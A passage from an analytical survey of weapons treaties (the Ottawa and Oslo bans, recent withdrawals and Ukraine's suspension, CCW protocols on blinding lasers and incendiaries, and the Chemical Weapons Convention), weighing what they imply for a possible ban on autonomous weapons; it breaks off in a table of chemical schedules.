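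In practice, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of organisations in more than a hundred countries, does most of the checking. It shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the ban. It publishes a yearly survey of mine use, production, stocks and casualties, drawn from public information, government reports and some field visits. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this the "de facto monitoring regime" for the treaty and stresses that it is not a formal inspection system. Its researchers can count the mines that governments declare and photograph those found in fields, but they cannot inspect depots.

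### Stockpiles, casualties and use

The ban's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 parties had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks they were required to destroy, and their deadlines had passed in 2008 and 2010. The protocol has no comparable requirement. The Campaign's list of states that make anti-personnel mines, or have not renounced making them, has shrunk to twelve, none of them a party to the ban. It finds signs of active production or development in only four: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

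Clearance has gone much more slowly. Of the 32 parties that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working towards them for twenty years or more. Oman finished in 2025, the first party to do so since 2020, according to UN News (2025). In February 2026 Croatia's interior minister announced that his country was free of mines, according to a demining news site. MAG, a British clearance charity, reports in its notice *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that clearance teams made 163 square kilometres safe and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

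The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded munitions fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. In 2025 there were 6,929, a five-year high, and about 84% of the victims were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest Landmine Monitor.

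These totals alone are weak evidence about either treaty, because they include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which neither treaty covers, and depend on how well victims can be counted in a war. The locations of the casualties are more informative. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, together just over half the world total, and neither country has accepted the ban or the protocol. In Syria the number rose by more than half, mainly because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, so many of them were probably hit by weapons that soldiers had laid or fired years before.

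Armed groups build improvised mines from whatever is at hand, so a ban on factories and exports does not stop their production. These mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, which a ban ought to reduce, tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the highest figure since 2011. Most new mine-laying by governments in those years was in wars fought by states outside the ban.

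Government use of anti-personnel mines is much rarer among parties to the convention than among non-parties. Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, all non-parties, laid mines in 2024 and 2025. Before the Ukraine war, the only confirmed use by a party's government was in Yemen, where troops laid mines near the capital in 2011. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of mining their disputed border. Both are parties, and Cambodia denied the accusation. The latest Landmine Monitor found evidence of new mines there but could not confirm who had laid them. The drafters wrote the convention's fact-finding procedure for this kind of dispute.

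The comparison favours the ban, but it does not prove that the ban caused the restraint. Governments chose which treaty to join, and those that expected to need mines tended to choose the protocol. Costa Rica has no army, so its clean record is not evidence that the ban works. Better evidence comes from states that joined the ban and later found that they might need mines.

### The five withdrawals

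On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced two weeks later that his government was preparing to leave too. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counts these withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

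All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, and some of their commanders had recently seen no need to leave. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry, better weapons could do the same job, and watching minefields around the clock would tie up too many people in peacetime. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, that his country could defend itself without leaving. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

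Supporters of withdrawal could reply that the war in Ukraine changed the assessment. Russia has attacked there with infantry on foot as well as with armour, and mines are a cheap way to slow such attacks along a border as long as Finland's. But Finland kept its 2025 review secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision rested on new military analysis and how much on the wish to send Russia a signal.

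The convention's exit clause probably also led these states to leave sooner. A state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. The drafters meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when it became a military disadvantage, but the clause also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister made much the same argument, saying that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare.

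The withdrawals were lawful, and the five states had to keep every obligation until the withdrawals took effect. Having left the ban, they are still bound by the conduct rules in Amended Protocol II, so any mines they now lay must meet its standards on detection, fencing and self-destruction.

A government that has destroyed its mines cannot quickly return to using them. Finland had destroyed about a million by 2015. In October 2026 it was seeking one million again, according to an Al Jazeera headline that appears in the Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to produce mines, which takes factories, money and time. By contrast, the United States abandoned the submarine rule with one signal on the day of Pearl Harbor, because its submarines were already at sea. The delay in rebuilding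 stocks is one practical advantage of a ban on possession over a rule on use.

The other parties reacted mildly, expressing "regret" at their December 2025 meeting in Geneva and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since early 2025, and membership stood at 162 in November 2026, down from a peak of 166.

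### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not follow its neighbours out of the convention, because its withdrawal would not take effect while it was fighting Russia. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it notified the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention. Under a draft law, the suspension would last until the end of the war.

Russia never joined the convention, so Ukraine could not claim that its enemy had broken the treaty first. It relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. The argument is that when Ukraine signed the mine ban, it counted on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that after the invasion it no longer could.

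The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects Ukraine's argument from changed circumstances. It points out that the convention applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, and that its exit clause shows the drafters considered states at war and decided to keep them in. Ukraine knew all this when it joined. The Campaign also argues that, under Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances does not apply in armed conflict. This goes further than the text, which only leaves open the questions that an outbreak of hostilities may raise. The case against Ukraine does not depend on this claim, because a treaty about a weapon of war can hardly treat war as an unforeseen circumstance, and the United States asked at Oslo for an easier way out in wartime and failed to get it.

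Ukraine has some support in general international law. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded that a state defending itself may suspend treaties that are incompatible with its self-defence. But the Commission also listed treaties on the law of armed conflict among those that normally stay in force during a war, so Ukraine's argument is respectable but would probably fail.

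The other parties took the same view in the final report of their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. They affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to stay engaged. Abramson notes that the convention has no provision for suspension. The meeting imposed no penalty, and it is hard to imagine European governments penalizing a country they were arming against an invader.

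Ukraine, a party to the ban, has apparently been using anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the Campaign reported growing indications that Ukrainian forces were using them, on an unclear scale, and social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making them. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using them. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and Ukraine still held old stocks that it should have destroyed by 2010. The ban thus failed in the same conditions as the submarine rule, in a major war against an enemy that was using the weapon freely, although Ukraine had never finished disarming.

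### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. The law of targeting already restricts its use, because an attack on a whole area may be indiscriminate and because submunitions that fail to explode act like landmines afterwards. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 made the danger of unexploded submunitions widely known.

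In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and Norway then copied Canada's method. In February 2007 it brought together governments to pursue a ban, and 46 of them committed to concluding one by the end of 2008. After further conferences, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, again under rules that would have let a two-thirds majority overrule objectors.

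The most difficult part was defining a cluster munition. Several governments wanted to exempt models with a low failure rate, which would have repeated the 1996 approach to mines. Evidence from Lebanon weakened the case for this. Tests had suggested that about one in a hundred of Israel's M85 submunitions, which have a self-destruct fuse, would fail, but investigators in the field found that roughly one in ten had. A rule based on failure rates would have relied on tests that did not predict what happened in battle. Britain, which had hoped to keep two of its types, gave both up in the last days of the conference.

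The drafters instead defined the weapon by features that an engineer can check on a drawing or a bench. A cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Munitions that release only flares, smoke or chaff, munitions built purely for air defence, and those that produce only electrical or electronic effects fall outside. So does any munition that has all five of the following features:

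- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

This last exclusion covers artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS. Each shell releases two submunitions that descend slowly, scan the ground with their sensors and fire a slug of metal through the roof of an armoured vehicle. The gunner chooses the area but not the vehicle. Under the ICRC's definition, a submunition that selects and strikes its own target would count as an autonomous weapon. In 2008, at least, the negotiators treated the ability to pick out a single target as a reason to permit a weapon. They were comparing a weapon that hits one tank with one that scatters explosives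 across a field, and the first is clearly better for anyone else in the field.

The other terms of the Convention on Cluster Munitions closely follow the Ottawa Convention. Parties must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten and report every year. The checks are weaker because parties can ask one another for clarification but have no established procedure for sending a fact-finding mission. Withdrawal again takes six months and cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is at war.

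The United States, Russia and China continued to discuss cluster munitions in the CCW. In 2011 they backed a draft protocol that would have banned types made before 1980 and let states keep newer ones under certain conditions. About fifty governments, many of them parties to the 2008 ban, opposed the draft because it would have given legal cover to weapons the ban had outlawed, and it failed for lack of consensus. This time the consensus rule helped the supporters of a ban, though critics could say they had blocked the only rules the biggest owners were ready to accept.

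### Cluster munitions in the Ukraine war

Parties to the ban have a very good record of compliance. There is no confirmed case of a party using, producing or transferring cluster munitions since joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), which published the main findings of *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*. Parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions holding 179 million submunitions. None has declared stocks left to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the same findings. However, only about half of the parties regularly file their yearly reports, so this record rests partly on a lack of information. In May 2026 someone used cluster munitions in the north of Mali, a party to the ban, but researchers could not establish who.

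Countries outside the ban still use cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022, and Iran, Myanmar and Thailand used them in 2025 or 2026. The recorded toll in 2025 was at least 1,063 people killed or injured, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties and old remnants the other 117. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) ranks the 2025 toll as the third-highest yearly total since 2010, behind a peak of 1,172 in 2022.

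The United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition. American officials defended the decision by saying that their shells' failure rate was below 2.35%, compared with 30 to 40% for Russian types. This argument fits the conduct model but is irrelevant under the 2008 convention, which bars its parties from transferring cluster munitions whatever their failure rate. Experience in Lebanon is a reason to be cautious about the American figure.

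Deliveries to Ukraine have also tested the commitments of parties that own no cluster munitions. Shortly before *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* went to print, the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the ban. Greece reportedly planned to send some through the Czech Republic, another party, though researchers could not confirm that any arrived. The convention defines a transfer as physical movement into or out of a country together with a change of ownership and control, so transit alone may not count. Whether transit is forbidden assistance is disputed. The convention also lets parties fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions but requires them to discourage that use. Those clauses made it easier for NATO members to join, and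 they leave parties considerable room to help a war effort that uses the weapon.

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). Like the departures from the mine ban, this was a lawful exit by a small country bordering Russia. No other party had left by September 2026, when the convention had 112 parties.

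### The states that stayed out

The main objection to the Ottawa and Oslo method is that the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. The two conventions have removed tens of millions of weapons from stockpiles, but most of the governments that held them were not about to use them. Russia, which uses both weapons on a large scale, has no treaty obligation to stop.

Supporters answer that a strong norm also restrains states that have not joined the treaty. The best evidence is the conduct of the United States, which stayed out of the mine ban because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. Yet Abramson records that, before the transfers to Ukraine, it had refrained from exporting the mines that the treaty bans, had produced no new ones, and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. In the UN General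 Assembly's yearly vote supporting the cluster munition ban in December 2025, 25 states that had not joined it voted in favour.

American restraint may also have come from the country having little use for mines in its wars of those years. Its decisions once the need appeared point that way. President Biden's government sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 despite an export moratorium dating from 1992 and its own 2022 policy. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would drop the geographic limits on American mines and let commanders decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones, which stop working after a set time. The 1996 protocol permits such mines, but the Ottawa Convention forbids them. In the same month the United States voted against the cluster munition resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. The norm made these weapons politically harder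 to use for about thirty years and spared some people from injury or death, but it gave way quickly once a government thought the weapons would help.

However, the case for rules that the main military powers accept is weaker than it looks. The United States and China have been parties to Amended Protocol II since the late 1990s and Russia since 2005, and the protocol changed their arsenals somewhat. China, for example, reported destroying hundreds of thousands of old mines that fell short of the protocol's standards. But Russia has still mined Ukraine so heavily that the mines have caused hundreds of casualties and contaminated vast areas. The protocol's rules on self-destruction, fencing and recording apply to Russia's scattered and hand-laid mines, but nobody has the power to check whether its troops follow them.

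The major powers signed the consensus treaty on mines, but it did little to control their conduct in a major war. The ban did control the stocks of most other states. Very few governments in the ban have used mines, and those that wanted the option back had to withdraw publicly, explain why and start buying mines again. Armies used anti-personnel mines widely but could find substitutes for them, as Latvia's commander argued in 2024. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up, and the states that now build most of them are mostly ones that stayed out of the Ottawa and Oslo treaties.

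## Blinding lasers and incendiary weapons: categories defined by design

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions define their weapons largely by testable features, such as what sets off the fuse or how much a submunition weighs. Two CCW protocols instead define weapons by what they were designed to do. Protocol III (1980) covers incendiary weapons, meaning munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), known as Protocol IV, covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Its rules are much stricter than those in Protocol III.

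| | Protocol III, incendiary weapons | Protocol IV, blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Attacks on civilians; air attacks on military targets among civilians | All use; transfer to anyone |
| Restricted | Ground attacks near civilians; burning forests | Use of all other military lasers, with precautions against blinding |
| Left free | Use against soldiers away from civilians; production, stockpiling and transfer | Production and stockpiling |
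| Inspection | None | None |

### How states agreed to ban blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough beam destroys part of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and doctors cannot repair the damage. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people unlawful. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

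Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. Experts at one meeting compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments that opposed a rule against blinding argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but most participants wanted a new CCW protocol. The ICRC published the findings and in 1994 produced a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

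Governments were then preparing for the 1995 CCW review conference, which they had called to revise the mine rules, but Sweden had insisted on leaving room for other proposals. At a preparatory meeting that January, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed it. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, who thought the difficulties for lawful military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits".

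Doswald-Beck believes that two products helped the campaign, because officials could see from them that blinding lasers were real and likely to spread. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" among the main uses. The US Army was hoping to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. The manufacturer described it as a device for detecting and jamming enemy optical equipment, but it could blind people permanently at up to a kilometre.

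In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on the American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry in July to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". The delegates used most of that phrase in the protocol, which they adopted on 13 October. It entered into force in 1998.

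Doswald-Beck calls the ban on blinding laser weapons the first since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used on the battlefield. She also notes that Britain put a dazzling laser on some warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it.

### What "specifically designed" covers

The delegations disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans took it to include a laser for which blinding was only one function. The French read it as "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second function. The British preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the text, so the ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

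Some delegations, including the American one, also wanted a figure for blindness, so that states could establish whether someone had violated the protocol. One delegation said its weapons designers needed it too. The text sets the threshold at 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, which means a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normally sighted person sees at 200. Professor Marshall, an expert on laser injuries, told delegates that the scale suited diseases such as cataract, which blur the sight, but not lasers, which destroy part of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because they had no other internationally recognised measure, and added a description of blindness in words.

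Britain and the United States feared that, despite the draft's exemption for accidental blinding, soldiers who used laser rangefinders might still face war crimes charges if they blinded someone by mistake. Germany replied that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals. The final text kept the exemption and made states responsible for taking precautions, including training their forces.

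Lasers aimed at optical equipment are a harder case. A beam that hits a camera may damage only the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through the lenses into the user's eyes. Article 3 exempts blinding as an incidental effect of using lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption does not cover blinding someone through binoculars, because that would be deliberate and direct. Her reading is sensible, but the article does not state it explicitly, and the European Parliament complained that the protocol left loopholes for weapons that target optics.

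Dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, are also lawful. Crootof (2015) notes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that American forces used them in Iraq. But any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. A soldier at a checkpoint could use the same device to dazzle a distant driver and permanently blind one who had come much closer. Because the ban depends on the device's design, only the duty to take precautions addresses the risk of using a dazzler too close to someone.

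The protocol does not restrict lasers that kill. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, calls this an anomaly and questions whether states should ban a technology based on the science and emotions of one period. An earlier Just Security piece criticised the ICRC for describing blind people as almost totally dependent on others. That criticism is fair, but it does not settle the argument about suffering. An army with blinding lasers would still have had rifles, so many of the people it blinded might otherwise have escaped injury.

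### Compliance without inspection

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and the chairman doubted that a production ban could work without intrusive checks. Austria proposed an article requiring the parties to consult one another about problems, and India strongly supported it, but the conference ran out of time for that too, and the protocol does not provide for inspections of laser factories or arsenals.

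Crootof, a law professor, doubts that the laser ban is a useful model but calls it the most successful ban on a new type of weapon. As of 2015, she wrote, no party had violated it and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. This record rests on the absence of known cases. A doctor may recognise a retinal burn but cannot tell from it whether the laser was designed to blind, to dazzle or to measure distance.

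The American rifle laser is better evidence. On 5 October 1995, the day the delegates settled the wording, the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel the programme. The manufacturer had described the system as a weapon against optical equipment, so the government could have argued that the laser passed the design test. It still cancelled a system that was ready for manufacture and that the Army wanted. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market. Both cases suggest that the negotiations and bad publicity restrained governments that had some interest in the weapon.

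By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties, including most of the major military powers. Egypt, Iran, North Korea, South Korea and Syria were among the states that had not joined.

### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

Incendiary weapons had a much longer military history than blinding lasers when states negotiated Protocol III. Air forces burned whole cities in the Second World War, and American forces used napalm, a thickened petrol that sticks to what it burns, in Vietnam. Some governments wanted a ban, but the protocol restricts only use near civilians. Speakers at a panel organised by the British campaign group Article 36 said the public had turned against these weapons. Article 36's *Challenging incendiary weapons* concludes that the rules, adopted at the urging of militarised states, kept the weapons formally acceptable.

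The definition in Protocol III also excludes many munitions that burn people. The treaty text (Overheid.nl, 1987) excludes munitions with incidental incendiary effects, such as those that produce smoke or light, and munitions that add an incendiary effect to blast, penetration or fragments, such as certain armour-piercing shells.

White phosphorus is the best-known example. It catches fire on contact with air and gives off thick white smoke, so armies use it to hide troops, mark targets and light up the ground at night. It can also burn people to the bone. Ibbotson and Shang (2025) explain that it falls outside the protocol because its main purpose is smoke or illumination and its incendiary effects are incidental. This is true of the usual shells, but the protocol classifies munitions rather than substances. A bomb designed mainly to burn people with white phosphorus would be an incendiary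 weapon, but a smoke shell with the same filling is not, even if it is fired to burn someone. In Fallujah in 2004, American troops fired white phosphorus at insurgents in trenches and holes to drive them into the open.

Because of this classification, the rule against air attacks on targets inside towns covers napalm, but only the general targeting rules apply to white phosphorus smoke munitions. The everyday meaning of "incendiary weapon" is wider than the treaty's. UNODA's *Incendiary Weapons* describes weapons that burn through the reaction of a flammable substance "such as napalm or white phosphorus", and omits the treaty's word "primarily".

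Human Rights Watch (2011) argues that the design test excludes munitions that cause cruel injuries and indiscriminate harm, and proposes widening the definition to cover all incendiary munitions. Burns injure civilians in the same way whatever the munition was designed to do. The test also gives weight to what manufacturers and governments say a munition is for, and they have an obvious interest in calling it a smoke shell.

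Defenders of the narrower definition can point to the lawful uses of smoke and marking munitions. A smokescreen can let soldiers retreat or reach their wounded without firing at anyone, and a marker can help a pilot hit the right building. Many ordinary explosive shells also start fires, so a definition based on effects alone might cover much of an army's artillery. These are good arguments against banning smoke shells, but not against restricting their use to burn people. Protocol IV handles the same problem better because it requires precautions with every military laser, including those not designed to blind. Protocol III has no such rule for the munitions its definition excludes. The 2026 drafting on autonomous weapons also involved a choice between "designed to" and "capable of".

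The United States joined Protocol III only in 2009. It reserved the right to use air-delivered incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons* lists recent use in Gaza, Afghanistan, Yemen, Syria and Ukraine. The protocol allows many uses of these weapons, so not all of that use broke it. The list is therefore better evidence that the rules are weak than that they are disobeyed.

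### The balloon declaration of 1899

States had tried an early ban almost a century before the laser protocol. At the Hague peace conference of 1899 they agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", wording broad enough to cover aeroplanes, which nobody had yet flown. The ban, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)*, was limited to five years and to wars between parties.

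The ban expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. China had ratified it less than ten months earlier. In 1907 the second Hague conference renewed it until the end of a third conference, as the FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records. The third conference never met, so the renewed ban technically remains in force. But France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had accepted the ban in 1899, did not ratify the renewal. It had no significant effect on bombing in the world wars.

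In 1899 governments could not yet judge the value of what they were giving up, so they kept the commitment short to let themselves reconsider. By 1907 aircraft looked more useful, and several of the main powers declined to renew it. In 1995, by contrast, governments knew quite precisely from prototypes and medical evidence what a blinding laser would do.

### Lasers as a precedent for autonomous weapons

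*Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 paper from Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, uses the ban on blinding lasers to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It finds that many of the same concerns arose in both debates. Governments in 1995 disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding lasers, and they settled the matter with a new rule. Many feared that a ban would hinder useful lasers, but armies went on developing laser guidance and surgeons now use lasers to correct eyesight. A ban on autonomous weapons would similarly still allow self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones.

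The proliferation argument is the most interesting because it appeals to the self-interest of strong armies. The ICRC expected blinding lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and a report on its 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep their monopoly for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch believes this prospect helped convince militaries that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. It makes the same case about autonomous weapons, citing a July 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called them the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

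Crootof replied the same month. From her own historical research and that of another lawyer, Sean Watts, she listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or has substitutes, if armies do not already rely on it, if its effects are familiar, if the ban is clear and narrow, and if other states can identify violations. She found that most of the conditions favoured the laser ban, but only one, the engagement of campaigners, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were a small category with well-understood effects, and dazzlers could often do the same job, whereas autonomous weapons can operate where a person would not survive or could not react fast enough.

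Twelve conditions drawn from a few cases cannot predict much on their own. Armies had relied on anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, and Crootof herself counts the mine ban as one that stigmatised a weapon. Her point about military value is stronger, and the experience with balloons supports it.

Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but concludes that this makes an early ban more urgent. A weapon's power can make a ban more valuable, but it can also make states less willing to accept one. The laser precedent shows only that governments can ban a weapon early when they have little to lose. Campaigners still need a reason for the main military powers to give up something they expect to need.

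A ban on autonomous weapons may also be harder to verify. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that these weapons differ in kind from those that states banned without inspections, such as blinding lasers. The difference between a lethal robot and a non-lethal one may be a few lines of code or a switch, which the owner could change before or after an inspection.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a ban would still be preemptive, because they defined autonomous weapons differently. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof wrote that armies were already using autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) includes in the category anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar, as well as automatic defences against incoming fire and many self-guided munitions. Under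 a definition that broad, a ban would require armies to give up weapons they have had for years, as the mine ban did. The negotiators of 1995 avoided this by banning only one narrow use of lasers and protecting the rest. A comparable rule for AI would have to single out a type of autonomous weapon that armies do not yet depend on, perhaps weapons designed to target people, and leave missile defences alone.

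## Chemical and biological weapons: bans with and without inspection

Chemical and biological weapons are a better test of what inspection adds than blinding lasers, whose ban has never had inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 define what they ban in nearly the same way, but only the chemical convention has an inspectorate.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

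Armies on both sides of the First World War used chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but governments could still make and store both. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to use gas against states outside the Protocol and against any enemy that used it first. These reservations reduced the ban to a promise not to use gas first, and they gave every government that feared an attack a reason to keep a stockpile.

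Italy was a party to the Geneva Protocol when its air force sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas and germ weapons in China. Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than the Protocol does, because Britain and Germany could retaliate in kind and Ethiopia and China could not. The Protocol may still have contributed to the restraint between Germany and the Western Allies.

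Iraq, also a party, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed their use from 1984 onwards, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of Iraq's own citizens.

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it entered into force in April 1997. It forbids chemical weapons at every stage from development to use. It allows no reservations to its articles, so a party may not use gas even in reply to a gas attack. The Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to check that parties comply.

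### The general purpose criterion

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Water companies kill bacteria with chlorine, and factories turn phosgene into plastics. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, is one chemical step from mustard gas. If the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had banned only a list of poisons, they would have had to shut down much of the chemical industry or leave chlorine and phosgene off the list. Military chemists could also have evaded the ban by slightly altering a listed molecule.

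The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Article II (text on the OPCW website) counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, police work, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

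The test therefore considers both a chemical's purpose and its type and quantity. Purpose distinguishes a plastics company's tank of phosgene from an army's shell filled with the same gas. Outsiders can check type and quantity even when a government lies about its purpose. A laboratory may need a few grams of sarin to test antidotes, but not a hundred tonnes. For the most dangerous chemicals, the Convention limits each party to one tonne in total for permitted purposes.

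The criterion also avoids the main weakness of the incendiary weapons protocol because it depends on the holder's purpose, not the manufacturer's. On 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Such cylinders normally hold industrial chlorine, but dropping one on people made it a chemical weapon regardless of why it had been filled.

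The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas, but its parties promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". Since governments can lawfully hold tear gas for their police, this part of the Convention works as a conduct rule inside a weapons ban.

### How the inspections work

Each country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and factories, its plans for destroying them, and any laboratories or other facilities designed to develop such weapons, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's National Authority for the convention. Inspectors then check the weapons against the declaration and watch their destruction. Governments also make yearly declarations about civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern.

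The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for civilian industry. The schedules determine who must declare what and how often inspectors come. The ban itself extends beyond the schedules, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

| Class of plant | Examples of the chemicals | Civilian use | OPCW industry inspections, 2025 |
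|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost none beyond research and medicine | 11 |
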